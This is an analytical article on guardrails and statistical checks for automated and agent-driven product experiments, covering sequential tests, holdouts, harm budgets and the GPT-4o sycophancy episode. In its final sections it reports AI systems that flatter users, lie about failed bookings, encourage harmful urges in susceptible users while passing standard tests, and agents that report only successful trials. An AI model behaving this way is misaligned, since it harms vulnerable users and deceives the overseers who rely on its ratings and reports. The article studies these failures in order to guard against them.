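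The calculation assumes that each day brings independent data. This isn't true when the same people use the app every day, so Ho and Thomas give each user a fixed window, such as seven days, and count the user's result only when the window closes. Their version also estimates some quantities that the theory treats as known. In simulations, it kept false positives below 5% when both groups had the same distribution of outcomes, but it didn't always do so when the groups had the same average but different distributions. A change that strongly affects a few users could make the distributions differ in this way.

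If the true fall is about half of m, the score may stay between the boundaries for a long time. Ho and Thomas therefore set a maximum test length, after which an undecided test counts as "no effect". That default is sensible for testing whether a feature brings a benefit. In the guardrail example, however, "no effect" means "no harm", so the default would approve the change. The company would need to reject undecided changes instead.

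In 46 experiments at Atlassian, the method needed a median of 45.5% fewer users than the fixed-length plan, although one experiment needed 3.4 times as many. Nobody knows the true effects of those changes, so we can't tell from the results how many decisions were wrong.

Some harms also appear only after the test has ended. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) addresses late outcomes with confidence sequences, which are ranges that stay valid each time researchers check the results. Its stated purpose is to report what the data show so far, and researchers may continue collecting data until they have observed every user for a set period.

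### When one metric ends the test

Stopping a test early because of its success metric leaves less data on the guardrail metrics. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for Meta that reads results daily from the fifth day. Each day, it calculates the probability that the final result would justify a launch. The rule is to launch the change if that probability is high enough and abandon it if the probability is low enough. On about 2,000 past experiments, the method cut the average length from 14 days to 8, with error rates consistent with the targets.

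Those error rates hold only if somebody acts on the verdict at once, and experiment owners often wait to see the guardrail metrics. Delaying a launch wastes time but doesn't increase false approvals. Continuing a test after the verdict is to abandon it gives a bad change more chances to reach the launch boundary. Perini and colleagues therefore propose that an automated agent carry out the verdict, with exceptions only for data-quality checks specified in advance.

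The proposal protects the success metric's error rate by removing the delay in which people look for harm elsewhere. If a guardrail test has 80% power over 14 days and each day adds the same amount of independent information, its power after 8 days is about 59%. At that point, the company must reject more harmless changes, keep the experiment running, or launch without passing the guardrail. An agent that enforces the stopping rule should therefore also have to wait for the guardrail tests, even though waiting would lose some of the saved time.

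### LinkedIn's rule for wider exposure

A company can also use a sequential test to decide how many people should receive a change while it is still under test. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe a system at LinkedIn that raises exposure through steps of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of traffic. It defines the risk of each step as

risk = |relative change in the metric| × share of users whom the change affects × share of traffic exposed.

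Suppose a change affects half of users and lowers a metric by 4% for them. The risk is 0.2% at the 10% step and 0.5% at the 25% step. If the tolerance is 0.25%, exposure can rise to 10% but not to 25%. The two shares in the formula have minimum values, so a very harmful change can't count as safe just because it reaches few people. The formula ignores whether the metric rises or falls, because an apparent improvement sometimes turns out to be bad.

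Every day, the system runs a version of Wald's test for each possible step and moves to the largest one the test accepts as tolerable. The error settings favour speed, allowing the test for each metric to accept a step that is too risky up to 20% of the time but to reject a tolerable one only 1% of the time. Xu and colleagues were comfortable with the 20% rate because LinkedIn had other ways to identify bad experiments quickly.

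LinkedIn monitors more than a hundred metrics in most experiments. Exposure can rise once about 80% of them pass, provided that none shows a clear breach. If the test is still inconclusive after seven days, the system recommends raising exposure anyway. A change can therefore reach 50% of traffic without the test having shown that its risk is tolerable.

The experiment runs at 50% for at least a week. The system then recommends full release unless it finds a significant fall in a metric or another warning sign, so the last step also doesn't require a test to rule out harm.

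The argument for this approach is that keeping exposure low isn't necessarily safer. Running a change on 10% of traffic for two weeks exposes the equivalent of 1.4 days of full traffic, while running it on 50% for two days exposes the equivalent of one day. In LinkedIn's example, only the shorter test could detect a 1% loss of revenue.

The team replayed the rule on 484 past experiments. After one day at 5% exposure, it would have raised exposure in 58% of them, and a full week of data would have led to the same recommendation in every one of these. In total, 71% of the experiments would have reached 50% exposure, in about half the time they actually took. These figures measure consistency and speed, not how many of the changes were harmful.

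### A hundred experiments a week

YouTube's development agent tests roughly 100 changes each week. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of them improve the success metric and the other 90 don't affect it. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the tests approve 8 useful changes and 4.5 useless ones, so 36% of approvals are mistakes. That adds up to 234 useless changes a year, any of which might harm something the tests don't measure. If only 2 changes in 100 improve the metric, 75% of approvals from the same tests are mistakes.

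An agent can also keep retrying. Suppose it tries 20 versions of an idea, and each lowers a guardrail metric by exactly the margin. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) evaluates methods for choosing among several candidates. It measures how often the chosen candidate truly breaks the guardrail, with a target of at most 5%. One method can choose none of them.

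The estimates for selected winners are also too high. If an agent tests 100 changes that have no effect, the best one will on average appear to improve the metric by about 2.5 standard errors. Perini and colleagues suggest shrinking such estimates towards zero. If real effects are typically about as large as the standard error, this shrinkage halves the estimate.

*Always-On Experimentation* (Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing a stream of AI-generated changes with no fixed end. The experimenter can add or remove a change at any time, as long as the decision depends only on past data. The method gives each change its own sequential test and limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of approvals that are wrong. If a change must be shown to lower the metric by less than 0.5% to be approved, the method can limit the expected share of approved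 changes that actually lower it by 0.5% or more. But with a 5% limit, about 50 of an agent's 1,000 approvals could still be wrong.

Any such correction needs a record of every attempt, including the failures. Wong (2026), in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, compared two kinds of log for the same 50 trials by an AI agent. The log that kept only successes omitted 43 of the trials. These were machine-learning tasks without live users, but an agent in a live test would also make the statistical correction useless if it reported only its successes.

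None of this prevents small losses from adding up. Suppose twenty accepted changes each lower a guardrail metric by 0.2%. Each approval is correct, because the true loss is within the 0.5% margin, but together the changes lower the metric by 1 − 0.998²⁰, or 3.9%. An agent that gets five such changes accepted every week reaches that total in four weeks. More data can make the problem worse, because larger tests approve more of these changes. A test with 80% power for harmless changes passes one of these changes 44% of the time, and a larger test with 96% power passes it 65% of the time.

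### Confirmation runs

Repeating a test on new users before release removes most of the lucky results. In the example with ten good ideas a week, a second test would leave about 0.2 useless approvals and 6.4 useful ones. The share of mistakes would fall from 36% to about 3%, but releases would be slower and 1.6 good changes a week would be lost. Repeating the test works less well against small, real losses, because the second test uses the same margin.

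*AutoLR* shows what can happen without confirmation. The system develops recommenders for a gaming community app run by the Chinese company NetEase. It compares each candidate with the current version on recorded data. If any guardrail metric falls by more than a set tolerance, the system rejects the candidate (DISCARD), whatever the gain elsewhere. Otherwise, a candidate with a large enough gain in the main score becomes the starting point for later experiments (KEEP), and one with a smaller gain is only stored (PACK).

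The guardrail is a hard constraint on the measured fall in the metric, with no allowance for measurement error. If the true fall equals the tolerance and the errors are symmetrical, the candidate passes half the time.

The system can give a candidate a KEEP after one measurement. In an audit of 1,586 evaluations, a reference threshold for KEEP was about as large as the ordinary spread between candidates. A feature that raises the threshold when results are noisy was switched off. A candidate that won by luck could therefore become the baseline for everything after it, a problem *AutoLR* calls the KEEP ratchet.

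*AutoLR* recommends repeating an evaluation under matching conditions before changing the baseline, and refusing the change if nobody has measured the noise. NetEase had not implemented or tested these safeguards. *AutoLR* also gives no procedure for rolling back a KEEP that later proves wrong. The immediate risk is mostly wasted work, because engineers still choose which candidates reach live tests, but if a system promoted live changes in the same way, wrongly kept changes would affect users.

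### Measuring the total

A company can use a long-lived holdout group to measure losses that are too small to detect one at a time. LinkedIn sometimes keeps about 5% of users on the old version for more than a month to check whether the effect of a new feature lasts. To measure an agent's total effect, a company could withhold all of the agent's changes from a random group of users.

This makes accumulated losses much easier to detect. A combined fall of 3.9% is about twenty times as large as a single fall of 0.2%, so an evenly split test needs about 1/380 as many users to detect it. A 5% to 95% split is less efficient, but it still needs only about 1/70 as many users as an even split needs to detect the 0.2% fall. As with opt-outs, the comparison has to include people who have since left.

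A holdout doesn't show which change caused the harm, and by the time it detects a loss, most users have already experienced it. People in the holdout group also miss any real improvements. Xu and colleagues found that teams often ended long holdouts without learning anything, and advise running one only to answer a clear question. For an agent that releases changes every week, one such question is how those changes together affect the guardrail metrics.

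The company could then set a cumulative harm budget, a limit on the total loss that an agent may cause over a period. None of the company systems described so far includes one. Suppose the budget is 1% a year, and each accepted change uses up its worst plausible loss. Two changes that barely pass a 0.5% margin would use up the whole budget. To leave room for 200 changes, each test would have to rule out a loss of 0.005%, which would take 10,000 times as many users as the 0.5% test. Counting each change's estimated loss instead would require fewer users, but it would undercount the harm, because an agent tends to select candidates whose guardrail results looked better than their true effects by chance.

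It is more practical to apply the budget to the holdout comparison and stop new releases when the worst plausible total loss reaches 1%. With a standard error of 0.2%, releases would have to stop at an estimated loss of about 0.67% if the comparison were read only once, and earlier if it were read daily.

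## How much performance do the constraints cost?

Constraints can reduce an agent's performance in four ways. The agent gives up reward when the most rewarding policy it has found would break a limit. It learns more slowly when it has to keep returning to a safe action instead of trying new ones. Checks block some useful, harmless changes. And people spend time setting limits, reading results and approving releases.

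Each effect of the constraints has to be measured differently. To measure the reward given up, a company has to compare the best policy within the limit with the best policy without it. In the notification example, the cap on opt-outs lowered extra opens from 1.6 to 1.3 per user, or by 19%, and the multiplier gave the rate at which opens would fall if the cap were tightened slightly further. To measure slower learning, the company has to compare a constrained agent with an unconstrained one that starts from the same knowledge, as the regret bounds for conservative bandits do. To estimate how many good changes its checks block, it would have to test a sample of rejected changes on users. Kuaishou published the reasons most of AgentX's 374 ideas failed before coding, but those reasons don't show how the ideas would have performed. To measure human time, the company has to record staff hours,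 because calendar days are a poor substitute.

### Five strategies at Kuaishou

Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, describe another development agent at Kuaishou, which adjusts how the app recommends shopping videos. The agent looks up past experiments, proposes a strategy, tests it on 10% of traffic against a control group of the same size, and uses the result to design the next one. It scores each strategy with the formula

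U = Σⱼ wⱼΔyⱼ − λ Σₖ wₖ max(0, −Δyₖ).

The first sum covers the core metrics that the agent is trying to raise, and the second covers the guardrail metrics. Δy is the measured change in a metric, scaled down if the measurement is unreliable, w is the metric's weight, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A guardrail metric lowers the score if it falls but adds nothing if it rises. If λ and all the weights are 1, a strategy that raises sales by 3% and lowers one guardrail by 1% scores 2, the same as one that raises sales by 2% and lowers no guardrail.

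The formula is therefore a soft penalty. Language models also screen each proposal before a test, and Jiang and colleagues describe the guardrails at that stage as hard constraints. But these models can only predict how users will respond to a proposal.

The table shows the five strategies in the order the agent tested them, followed by the strategy that human experts reached. Sales are the value of goods sold, and the ranges in brackets are confidence intervals. The guardrail average covers four metrics, including sales through live streams.

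| Strategy | Days of tuning | Change in sales | Average guardrail change | Change in live-stream sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.123% (−3.38 to 5.62) | −0.405% | −1.245% (−2.60 to 0.11) |
| 2 | 1 | +2.566% (0.20 to 4.93) | −0.343% | −1.136% (−2.51 to 0.24) |
| 3 | 2 | +2.902% (0.38 to 5.43) | +0.198% | −0.108% (−1.57 to 1.35) |
| 4 | 2 | +3.253% (1.41 to 5.10) | +0.166% | +0.294% (−0.78 to 1.37) |
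| 5 | 2 | +4.829% (2.38 to 7.27) | +0.342% | +0.812% (−0.43 to 2.05) |
| Experts' final | 14 | +2.679% (−0.22 to 5.58) | −0.076% | −0.636% (−1.99 to 0.71) |

Sales and guardrails both improved, but this doesn't show that the guardrails didn't limit sales. The agent kept searching between strategies, so the later ones may be better only because it had learned more. Each strategy also sold more than the one before it, while its guardrails fell by the same total or less (and not at all in strategies 4 and 5). With equal weights, the formula would rank the five in the same order whatever the value of λ, including zero. The agent never had to choose between a strategy with higher sales and one with safer guardrails, so the results don't show how much it would lose in sales by choosing the safer one. A second agent with λ set to zero and the same number of rounds might have reached a larger gain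 in sales, or the same gain sooner.

The averages also hide changes in individual metrics. Strategy 3 has a positive average even though live-stream sales fell, because sales across the platform rose by 0.639%. None of the guardrail changes is clearly different from zero, including those for strategy 5. A non-inferiority test is more informative. With a 0.5% margin, strategy 5 would pass on all four guardrails, while every other strategy in the table, including the experts', would fail on live-stream sales. This is reasonable evidence that strategy 5 doesn't cause a large immediate loss, but two days of tuning can't reveal a harm that takes weeks to develop.

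The company also chose the guardrails, which are live-stream sales, watch time, and the platform's total sales and orders. They stop one part of the business from growing at the expense of another, but a purchase that the customer later regrets still improves two or three of them. The study therefore can't show how much performance an agent would lose if its constraints protected customers.

The agent took 8 days to complete five rounds, while the experts took 14 days to complete ten. People screened the agent's proposals only for system-level risks and didn't judge whether a strategy was worth having. The comparison uses calendar days and leaves out the hours people spent screening. The agent's lead of 2.15 percentage points over the experts in sales could be due to chance, since the interval around it is roughly ±3.8 points if the two tests were independent.

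### Seven months without curators

In the marketing trial by Jeunen and colleagues, who work for the vendor Aampe, agents messaged a random 90% of about 8.8 million users, and the rest received the company's usual messages. Marketers curated the content, audiences and strategies for the first four months. The agents then kept learning for seven months without the marketers, using only a fixed library of components.

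The table gives the lift in the number of days on which users took each type of action, compared with the usual messages. "Intent" covers early steps towards a purchase, and "conversion" covers late ones.

| Activity | With curation | Without curation |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the app from a notification | +65.3% (±1.31) | +57% (±0.11) |
| Any engagement | +2.8% (±0.19) | +2.4% (±0.21) |
| Intent | +0.3% (±0.23) | +0.2% (±0.27) |
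| Conversion | +0.3% (±0.24) | +0.2% (±0.27) |

The lift in engagement shrank by about 15% in the second phase, and the lifts in intent and conversion by about 26%. The last two became too small to distinguish from zero. Over the seven-month trial, the lifts levelled off for about four months and then declined towards the end.

Users were assigned at random to the agents or the usual messages, but the phase without curators came after the phase with them. Comparing against the control group removes seasonal effects that influence everyone equally, but it can't separate the effect of losing the curators from users growing tired of the agents' messages, which might have happened anyway. To measure the value of curation, the company would have had to withdraw it from a random half of the agents' users.

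Even that experiment would measure the value of marketing work. The marketers supplied greetings, offers and tones of voice to make the messages more effective. A safety overseer would look for messages that pressure or upset people, and removing those might lower the lift. The primary metrics don't include opt-outs, complaints or well-being, so the trial can't show whether the agents treated users worse without curators.

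The frozen library also limited the agents' actions, so the trial gives a rough idea of how much such a limit reduces performance. Over seven months, agents that couldn't use new material kept about 85% of their earlier lift in engagement. The decline near the end suggests that the loss grows as the library ages.

The measured performance loss from a limit also depends on the metric. The agents increased the number of days with an open from a notification by 65%, but the number of days with a conversion by only 0.3%. A cap on messages could therefore remove many of those opens while losing the company few orders, but the trial didn't test a cap.

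### Rules that helped agents finish their tasks

A constraint can improve performance if breaking it also means failing the task. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested symbolic guardrails, which are ordinary programs that refuse forbidden actions, as opposed to language models that judge whether an action looks safe. For example, before an airline agent cancels a ticket, the program checks that the ticket belongs to the customer who asked.

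The agents' prompts contained the same written rules with and without the guardrail programs, and another language model played the user. In the table, violations are the share of tasks in which an agent without guardrails broke a rule that a program could have enforced. The p-value is the probability of a difference in success at least this large if the guardrails had no effect.

| Agent | Tasks | Violations without guardrails | Success without guardrails | Success with guardrails | p-value |
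|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| Airline service, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |

The guardrails blocked every attempt to break these rules. Task success was higher with the guardrails on in all four comparisons, but the improvement is statistically clear only for the in-car and medical agents. The airline agent on GPT-5 completed one more task out of 50, and a test that small can't rule out a modest loss. The medical result also depends on the comparison. An unguarded version that wrote its own database requests, instead of using a fixed set of tools, succeeded 64% of the time, and the guarded agent's lead over it could be chance.

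Hong and colleagues suggest, based on the logs, that error messages explain the improvement. A blocked agent learns which rule it was about to break and can try another way, instead of finishing with the wrong result. Task success is a good measure of the combined loss from staying within the limit and from programs wrongly blocking legitimate actions. It doesn't include the time that engineers need to write the programs, which may be modest for rules like these, since 95% of the enforceable ones needed only simple checks.

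The programs could enforce 74% of the rules that applied to the three agents. The rest included rules against inventing information or offering medical opinions, which depend on what a sentence means. The medical rules came from language models, so a hospital's real rules might be harder to enforce.

These results don't carry over easily to agents that maximise engagement. Some of the simulated airline customers ask for refunds that the rules forbid, and an agent that grants one has made a mistake by the airline's standard. But a notification agent that sends an upsetting message is still rewarded if the user opens it. A limit that blocks the message takes away that reward, and error messages and retries can't be expected to recover it.

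### Restraint that paid later

Some companies have found that restraint raises engagement after an initial loss. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects such cases from public evidence and a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, it was higher than in the control group |
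| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | After three months, it had recovered and risen above the comparison group's |
| Facebook removed quality terms, such as those against clickbait, from some users' ranking | After a month, impressions were up about 0.4% | After two years, these users were less active |

In all three cases, a short test would have favoured the worse option. Most companies' experiments run for two weeks or less. If YouTube had used watch time as a guardrail with a 0.3% margin, a three-week test would have rejected the change that eventually raised watch time. Engagement guardrails can therefore wrongly block changes that protect users, and a company won't notice this unless it runs some tests for months.

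Other notification experiments had similar results. In a Twitter experiment described in *Should I send this notification?* (2022), the best-performing agent sent fewer notifications than the existing system, users opened a larger share of them, and daily active users rose. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram substantially reduced its notifications with no decline in engagement. It sent those most likely to change what a user did instead of those most likely to get a click. However, both companies reduced notifications by improving how the system chose them, not simply by imposing a cap.

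More prompting can also increase usage. When Pinterest tested badges, the small counters that draw people back to an app, daily active users rose by 7% at first. After more than a year the effect had shrunk but was still 2.5%, so removing the badges would have reduced daily active users in the long run as well.

### How many advertisements?

Advertising is a useful test because a company can measure both the burden advertisements place on users and the revenue they bring in. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, randomly assigned over five million users of an Android app store to see between one and six advertisements per search for 66 days. Showing six advertisements instead of one raised revenue per user by 43%. Users installed up to 5% fewer apps, searched up to 3% more and were up to 2.2% less active each day.

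Activity was still declining among users who saw at least four advertisements per search, so the long-run loss may be larger. But if revenue is proportional to activity, users would have to become another 30% less active before showing six advertisements earned less than showing one.

Rashid and Yoganarasimhan then built an algorithm that uses recent revenue and installs to set the number of advertisements for each search term. In a 22-day deployment, it showed an average of 3.1 advertisements per search. It earned about as much as always showing five, and users installed about 3% more apps. As at Kuaishou, a better policy eased the conflict between two goals, but the platform could still have gained more installs by giving up revenue.

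Restraint made more commercial sense at Google. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) found that people who had seen poor advertisements became less likely to notice or click on later ones. Google depends on those clicks, so this reaction directly reduced its revenue. The findings led the company to halve the advertising load on its mobile search pages.

Facebook's users react much less to advertisements. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, gave US users a browser extension that hid most advertisements. Users saw 82% fewer advertisements relative to other content, but spent only 6% more time on Facebook. The response was no stronger after nineteen weeks, and there was little sign that advertisements had been driving people to rival services. At the same price per advertisement, Facebook would keep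 about a fifth of its advertising revenue from such users (0.18 × 1.06).

However, advertising may not be a serious harm to these users. Hiding ads didn't change how much money they wanted to give up Facebook for four weeks. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) also found no significant difference in how much people benefited from Facebook with and without ads, in a sample of 53,083 users from a nine-year experiment. The Facebook results show that a company can lose a great deal from restraint without users gaining much that these studies could detect.

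### Do safety and profit agree in the long run?

One could argue from these cases that a company with a long enough horizon will protect its users, because harming them eventually drives them away. This holds generally only if changes that harm users but raise engagement now lower it later. Such reversals happen, but the experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted considered them rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, the results at two weeks and at two months supported the same launch decision 95% of the time.

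That evidence has gaps because companies usually stop tests that start badly, and few tests run for long. Two months is too short to detect a reversal like the one in Facebook's ranking experiment. The known reversals also mostly involve particular kinds of change, including changes to content quality, pricing and aggressive charging in games. Restraint is therefore more likely to benefit a company in those areas than elsewhere, but a company can't assume that it will.

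The argument fails most clearly when a harm doesn't reduce use. X's algorithmic feed shifted some political attitudes while engagement rose, so a company would have no engagement-based reason to correct that shift, however long its horizon. The argument also fails when users put up with a burden because they have no good alternative, or when the loss comes too late to matter to decision-makers. In the notification example, the busy policy stayed ahead for about three and a half years, far longer than most managers or development agents would wait.

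Long-run profit is also a proxy for users' interests. A year of fewer notifications led people to spend more time on Facebook, which could mean that they enjoyed it more or that they found it harder to stop. To tell which, the company would have to measure something other than use, such as whether people are later glad they spent the time.

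## Which harms pass through the checks?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had done well in the company's tests, including a live A/B test. But the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call such approval-seeking behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

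### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its chatbots on several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

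A small change in weights can make a flattering reply beat a frank one. Suppose the flattering reply scores 0.2 lower on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on predicted thumbs-up (the numbers are invented). With weights of 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.1 on thumbs-up, the frank reply wins by 0.13. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering reply wins by 0.01, even though the primary signal still counts against it.

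| Check | What it looked at | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | No test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Flattering a well-meaning user was outside their main focus |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Flattery can raise all of these |
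| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it slightly off, but the company launched anyway |
| Monitoring after release | Early usage and user feedback | It could detect the problem only after the release |

Only the testers noticed anything before the launch, and OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a somewhat different account, based on interviews with employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to validate people, and set up an internal channel to discuss its sycophancy. But people in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI launched it because of the positive test results, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

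By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was also sycophantic, but the company didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. Algorithms that fall back on a baseline policy have the same problem if that policy is harmful.

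Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn update was live for only a few days, so it can't account for all of the cases. A list of cases also doesn't show how often the chatbot caused the crisis.

### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised sycophancy tests, more weight for hands-on testing and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

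The sycophancy tests came within months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a sycophancy score that the company used as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The drop in live traffic is the better evidence, because a model trained on a score can learn to improve the score without becoming less sycophantic. But the live results are broken down by subscription, which doesn't show whether the remaining sycophancy is concentrated among vulnerable people.

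According to the same document, emotional dependence was hard to measure, partly because it seemed rare. Two months later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for it and for conversations with people showing signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran these tests retrospectively on the August model. The table gives the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's policies.

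| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Eleven existing categories | 65.3% to 93.3% | 70.6% to 95.9% |

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the August scores greatly overstate how often ordinary users received bad responses. The scores still show that a model can improve on sycophancy while failing most of the difficult cases of another problem that no test covers yet.

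More recent work tries to make tests resemble real use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out that hand-written test prompts can be unrepresentative and that models may recognise them as tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments. The conversations come only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and exclude any with attached files. Old conversations also can't show how people would have responded to a new model over the following weeks.

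OpenAI's published results on sycophancy and distress are mostly test scores. They don't show whether a tester's doubts have since delayed a launch, or whether training now gives more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't isolate the effect of thumbs-up ratings. A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested that effect separately in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they trained the chatbot towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones.

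| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
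| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large.

In the first version of the experiment, every user rewarded harmful replies. The researchers then changed the therapy-style conversations so that only a small group did. The background notes for these users contained hints that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, while the notes for the others described independent people. Even when the susceptible group was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful urges in that group and give everyone else suitable advice. This earned more reward than treating everyone the same. The chatbot also learned this behaviour when the notes distinguished the two groups by something other than gullibility.

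Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original, because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy-style conversations, but they improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. A company relying on those scores would have become more confident in a chatbot that still behaved harmfully.

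The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations from the training data if it judged the chatbot's reply harmful. This often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began steering people away from booking at all, a subtler behaviour that the judge was worse at recognising. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

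The researchers decided which simulated users would reward harmful replies. In the advice scenario, users enjoy the harmful activity and then rate the chatbot more highly, which the researchers describe as unrealistic. The results therefore don't show how many real people would reward such replies. But the argument depends less on that number because a small minority was enough in the 2% experiment.

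No direct replication with real users appears to have been published. Williams and colleagues cite a separate study in which training on human evaluators' ratings taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. Evidence from production systems is consistent with these findings. When Han and colleagues rewarded predicted Love reactions at Meta, safety scores fell, and after OpenAI added a reward for thumbs-up ratings, GPT-4o became more sycophantic. Neither case shows that a chatbot singled out vulnerable users.

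### Four blind spots

An average can hide a harm that falls on a few people. Suppose a change raises some harm, such as the share of people who stop seeing their friends, by 10 percentage points among a susceptible 2% of users and doesn't affect anyone else. The average rises by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points, which a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.5 points is designed to pass. If the change also reduces the harm by 0.3 points among the other 98%, the average falls by about 0.09 points and the guardrail metric seems to improve. On a service with 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in the spring of 2025, the change would harm a million more people in the susceptible group.

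Real harms can be even rarer. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. A change that doubled this rate would add 0.07 percentage points, about a seventh of a 0.5-point margin. An ordinary test for deterioration would need about 34,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, if the company could classify every user correctly. If the company wrongly flagged 1% of unaffected users, the test would need about 360,000 in each group. A large company could run either test, but only if it had decided to measure this harm and chosen a small enough margin.

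Some harms take longer to develop than the test lasts. Suppose a chatbot increases the share of people who depend on it by 0.02 × w² percentage points after w weeks. The rise is 0.08 points after two weeks, 0.5 after five and 2 after ten, so a two-week test would easily pass the change. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

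Other harms never enter the data. In the booking experiment, the simulated user couldn't see that the tool had failed, so when the agent lied about the booking, the records showed a satisfied user. In early 2025, OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of psychological distress.

The hardest case is a metric that improves because of the agent's influence on the user. Suppose a chatbot's advice gets worse, and user satisfaction would fall from 70 to 60 points if users could judge the advice accurately. Flattery adds 12 points, so the survey shows 72. A stricter margin wouldn't help, because the metric has risen. User tampering in recommenders can have the same effect.

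All four blind spots may have contributed to the problems with the GPT-4o update. Its worst effects could have fallen on a small group and developed over weeks, the company had no test for sycophancy, and flattery improved the ratings.

### How optimisation wears a guardrail down

A guardrail can also become less effective with use, even if nobody changes it. Suppose an agent generates many candidate changes, 2% of those that pass the guardrail cause a harm it can't detect, and these harmful candidates earn the most reward. The table shows how often the agent's top choice is harmful.

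| Candidates compared | Chance that the winner is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

An audit of random candidates would find the guardrail 98% reliable, but an agent choosing among 200 candidates would almost always release a harmful one. Repeating the live test on new users would remove candidates that won by chance, but it wouldn't catch the harmful one, because the guardrail misses the same harm every time.

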